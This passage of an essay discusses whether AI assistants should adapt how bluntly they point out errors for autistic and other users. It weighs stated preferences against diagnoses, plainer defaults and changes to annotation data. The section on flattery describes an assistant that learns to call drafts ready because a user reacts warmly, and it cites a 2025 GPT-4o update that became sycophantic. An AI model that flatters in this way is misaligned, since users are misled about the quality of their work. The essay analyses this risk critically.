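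According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also adds a default of following relevant social norms. A model then has to judge whose norms are relevant. In the grant example, these could be the norms of the user, the funder or the annotators whose choices shaped the model, and the three may differ on how plainly to point out a mistake.

All of this describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases.

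### The case for adapting

The best reason to adapt is that some users may not understand the assistant's default phrasing. If a user can't tell from a softened answer that a budget is wrong, the assistant has failed at the task, even if the user found the answer pleasant. A plainer answer would then improve access, as larger print does for someone with poor eyesight. This argument depends on how many users misread softened answers, which nobody has measured.

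Other users understand the hints but would rather not work them out. Their case for adaptation rests on respect for different norms. If misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, as Milton argued, it is unfair that autistic people do most of the adapting. Software can also change its wording easily, while a colleague may find it hard to change lifelong habits.

An assistant can be direct with autistic people even though they will meet softened criticism at work and some might say they should get used to it. They can ask the assistant to explain a manager's email, as many already do, without having to decode the assistant's own comments as well.

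Adapting could also save users effort. Members of the Reddit communities that Çarık and colleagues studied wrote standing instructions to get answers they could use, which people who liked the default didn't have to do. A setting would reduce this work, and an assistant that correctly inferred the preference would remove it. The saving disappears if users have to keep correcting wrong guesses.

### Preferences and diagnoses

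An assistant can adapt to a stated preference, such as "put the verdict first", or to a diagnosis, such as "I am autistic". The preference describes the answer the user wants, but the diagnosis leaves the model to infer this from what it has learned about autistic people, including stereotypes. In the disclosure audit by Wohn and colleagues, this led models to recommend avoiding parties and dates more often when users said they were autistic. Wohn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to a man who introduced himself as an autistic dad.

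Even an accurate belief about a group can be a poor guide to its members. In the earlier made-up comparison of annotators, the first group chose the softer answer 70 per cent of the time on average, and the second group 60 per cent. If the second group is autistic and tastes in each group follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of autistic people would choose the blunt answer more than half the time, compared with 16 per cent of the first group. A rule that gave every autistic user blunt answers would suit fewer than a third of them.

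A diagnosis can still be a reason to ask. If a user mentions being autistic, the assistant could offer to state its verdicts first, and drop the subject if the user declines. Offering this to everyone would be better still, since many people who would like plainer answers aren't autistic and some autistic people don't know they are.

Stated preferences also expose less private information. In earlier research that Wohn and colleagues describe, some autistic participants felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice. Others feared that the model would stigmatize them or that a data leak would reveal their autism. A leaked note that someone likes the verdict first would do much less harm than a leaked diagnosis, although a detailed profile of how someone communicates could still hint at a diagnosis.

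Private information can reach the wrong people through an assistant's drafts as well as through leaks. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same principle, if the grant applicant had disclosed autism, the assistant shouldn't mention it in a covering letter to the funder unless asked to.

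### Manner, content and flattery

Personalisation becomes more dangerous when it changes the assistant's conclusions. In the grant example, every style of answer should leave the user knowing that the total is wrong and that they need to fix it before sending the application. The order of the points, the length and the amount of praise can vary.

Some content should depend on the user too. An applicant who asks only about spelling should get mostly spelling corrections, and one who says the funder caps awards at £4,000 needs to hear that the real total is over the limit. In both cases the user has supplied a fact about the task. A guess about what autistic people can cope with should not change which faults the assistant reports.

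Manner and content can be hard to separate. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI treating passages on kindness and love of humanity as style guidance, because these values can affect what a model does. Softening an answer can also change what a reader learns from it, even when the writer meant to change only the tone. Developers should therefore check what users conclude from each style of answer as well as what the answer literally says.

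The same problem makes flattery hard to rule out. An assistant that learns from one user's reactions may call drafts ready more often if that user responds warmly each time it does. OpenAI believes ratings from ChatGPT users probably had a similar effect in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but that update changed the model for everyone, so many people noticed. A user whose assistant gradually became more flattering might think their writing had improved.

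Choosing the traits carefully would reduce this risk. A personal weight for lists or paragraphs is unlikely to hide a budget error. But Movva and colleagues found that one trait in Community Alignment is optimistic framing that omits critique, and a personal weight for that trait could easily hide such an error because it combines tone with missing content.

Developers could also have the assistant decide what is wrong with a draft before it sees the user's style profile, then use the profile only to word the answer. To check this, they could submit the same draft under every setting and compare the faults reported. According to KIberblick, the Model Spec sets a similar standard, under which users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

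Another objection is that adapting makes an assistant inconsistent. If two people working on the same application paste in the same draft, the assistant might tell one "Don't send it yet" and the other "Nearly there, with one thing to fix." The difference is harmless unless the style setting also changes the content, so that only one of them learns that the draft's total is wrong.

Adapting to each user makes testing harder. Four style settings with three levels each give 81 combinations, and a model may behave well in most of them and badly in a few. But a single default wouldn't guarantee consistency either, since Klem and Peters found that assistants from the same companies softened their replies more in apps than through the API.

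### A plainer default for everyone

People who don't know that they are missing hints won't ask for plainer answers, so the default matters even if users can change it. One option is a plainer default for everyone, in which the assistant states its verdict directly, hedges only when it is unsure and keeps some warmth. For the grant application, it might write, "The case for funding is strong. Don't send it yet, though, because the budget total should be £4,300." This wording praises the application without making the user infer the verdict. It would probably suit some of the autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, who disliked padding but still wanted a kind word.

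A plainer default would treat everyone the same, so it needs no diagnosis, profile or guess about the user. It might also help people reading in a second language, who may not realise how strongly "you might just want to" is meant. But it would be closer to Dutch norms than Japanese ones, judging by the small study by Havaldar and colleagues, in which the Dutch annotators favoured directness and the Japanese annotators favoured politeness.

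In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis about adults with ADHD, Mockaitytė (2025) warns that favouring one cognitive style could make assistants less comfortable for people with other styles. The thesis cites evidence that adults with ADHD use more words to tell a story, and suggests that training assistants towards the majority's concise style could exclude them. However, people who write at length don't necessarily want long answers.

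Whether a plainer default is better depends on how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10 per cent of users miss the budget error if the answer is soft and 2 per cent miss it if the answer is plain, but 20 per cent find the plain answer slightly unpleasant. For every 100 users, the plain default prevents 8 missed errors and causes 20 mild irritations, so it is better if a missed error is more than 2.5 times as bad as an irritation. A missed error is surely that much worse in a grant application, but it may not be in a poem for a friend's birthday.

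The default could therefore vary with the task rather than the person. The assistant would be plain when a mistake would be serious and gentler when little depends on the answer. It would still have to judge the stakes, but deadlines and budgets are easier to recognise than a user's neurotype.

Developers could test this by randomly giving users the current default, the plainer default, or the current default with a plain verdict added at the top. They would then ask users what is wrong with the draft and whether it is ready to send, and only afterwards how the answer felt. If the added verdict prevented most misunderstandings, developers could leave the rest of the answer as soft as most users like it. The test should include autistic and non-autistic people, and run for several weeks in case users get used to the new style.

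### Changing the data instead

Developers could also change the preference data from which assistants learn their conversational style, most obviously by recruiting autistic annotators. The majority of the pool would still outvote them, so developers would need to analyse the autistic annotators' labels separately and ask them how they interpreted each answer. If many of them read the reassuring answer as permission to send the application, developers would have a reason to change that answer even if most of the pool preferred it.

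The answers also need to differ in directness. Developers could ask one model for several versions of each answer, from a plain verdict to a hint. Before paying annotators, they could use the method of Movva and colleagues to check that the versions differ as intended, so they don't buy thousands of comparisons that can't measure a preference for directness.

Forced choices leave out other information. Mockaitytė points out that annotators can't reject both answers, and suggests collecting open-text comments. In the grant example, an annotator could write that the plain answer was clear but needed a kind word, which would give the developer a third answer to try.

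The last proposal is to keep disagreement in the labels. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling several people's ratings of the same answer and measured how much each reduced the toxicity of the trained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
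| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 per cent better than using only the majority rating, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording that opinion was divided, or how strongly people felt. The worst method also had far less training data, because people disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers.

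In the same experiments, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than a two-point one. Part of that gain may again come from extra data, because the two-point version left out neutral ratings. Asking annotators how much a difference matters could help with directness too, since their choice alone doesn't record this.

Toxicity is also an easier target than tone, because less of it is usually better. People want different degrees of directness, and training one model on everyone's ratings would still produce one default manner. To serve the minority, a developer would have to use that disagreement, either by fitting weights to each user or by offering styles that match the main clusters of preference.

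Fitting personal weights requires a record of which annotator made each choice, and comparing neurotypes requires asking annotators for theirs. Both create a privacy risk if the dataset is public, because an annotator's age, country, job and neurotype together might identify them. Developers could make the neurotype question voluntary and publish the answers without the other details. They could also keep the full profiles private and run analyses for outside researchers on request.
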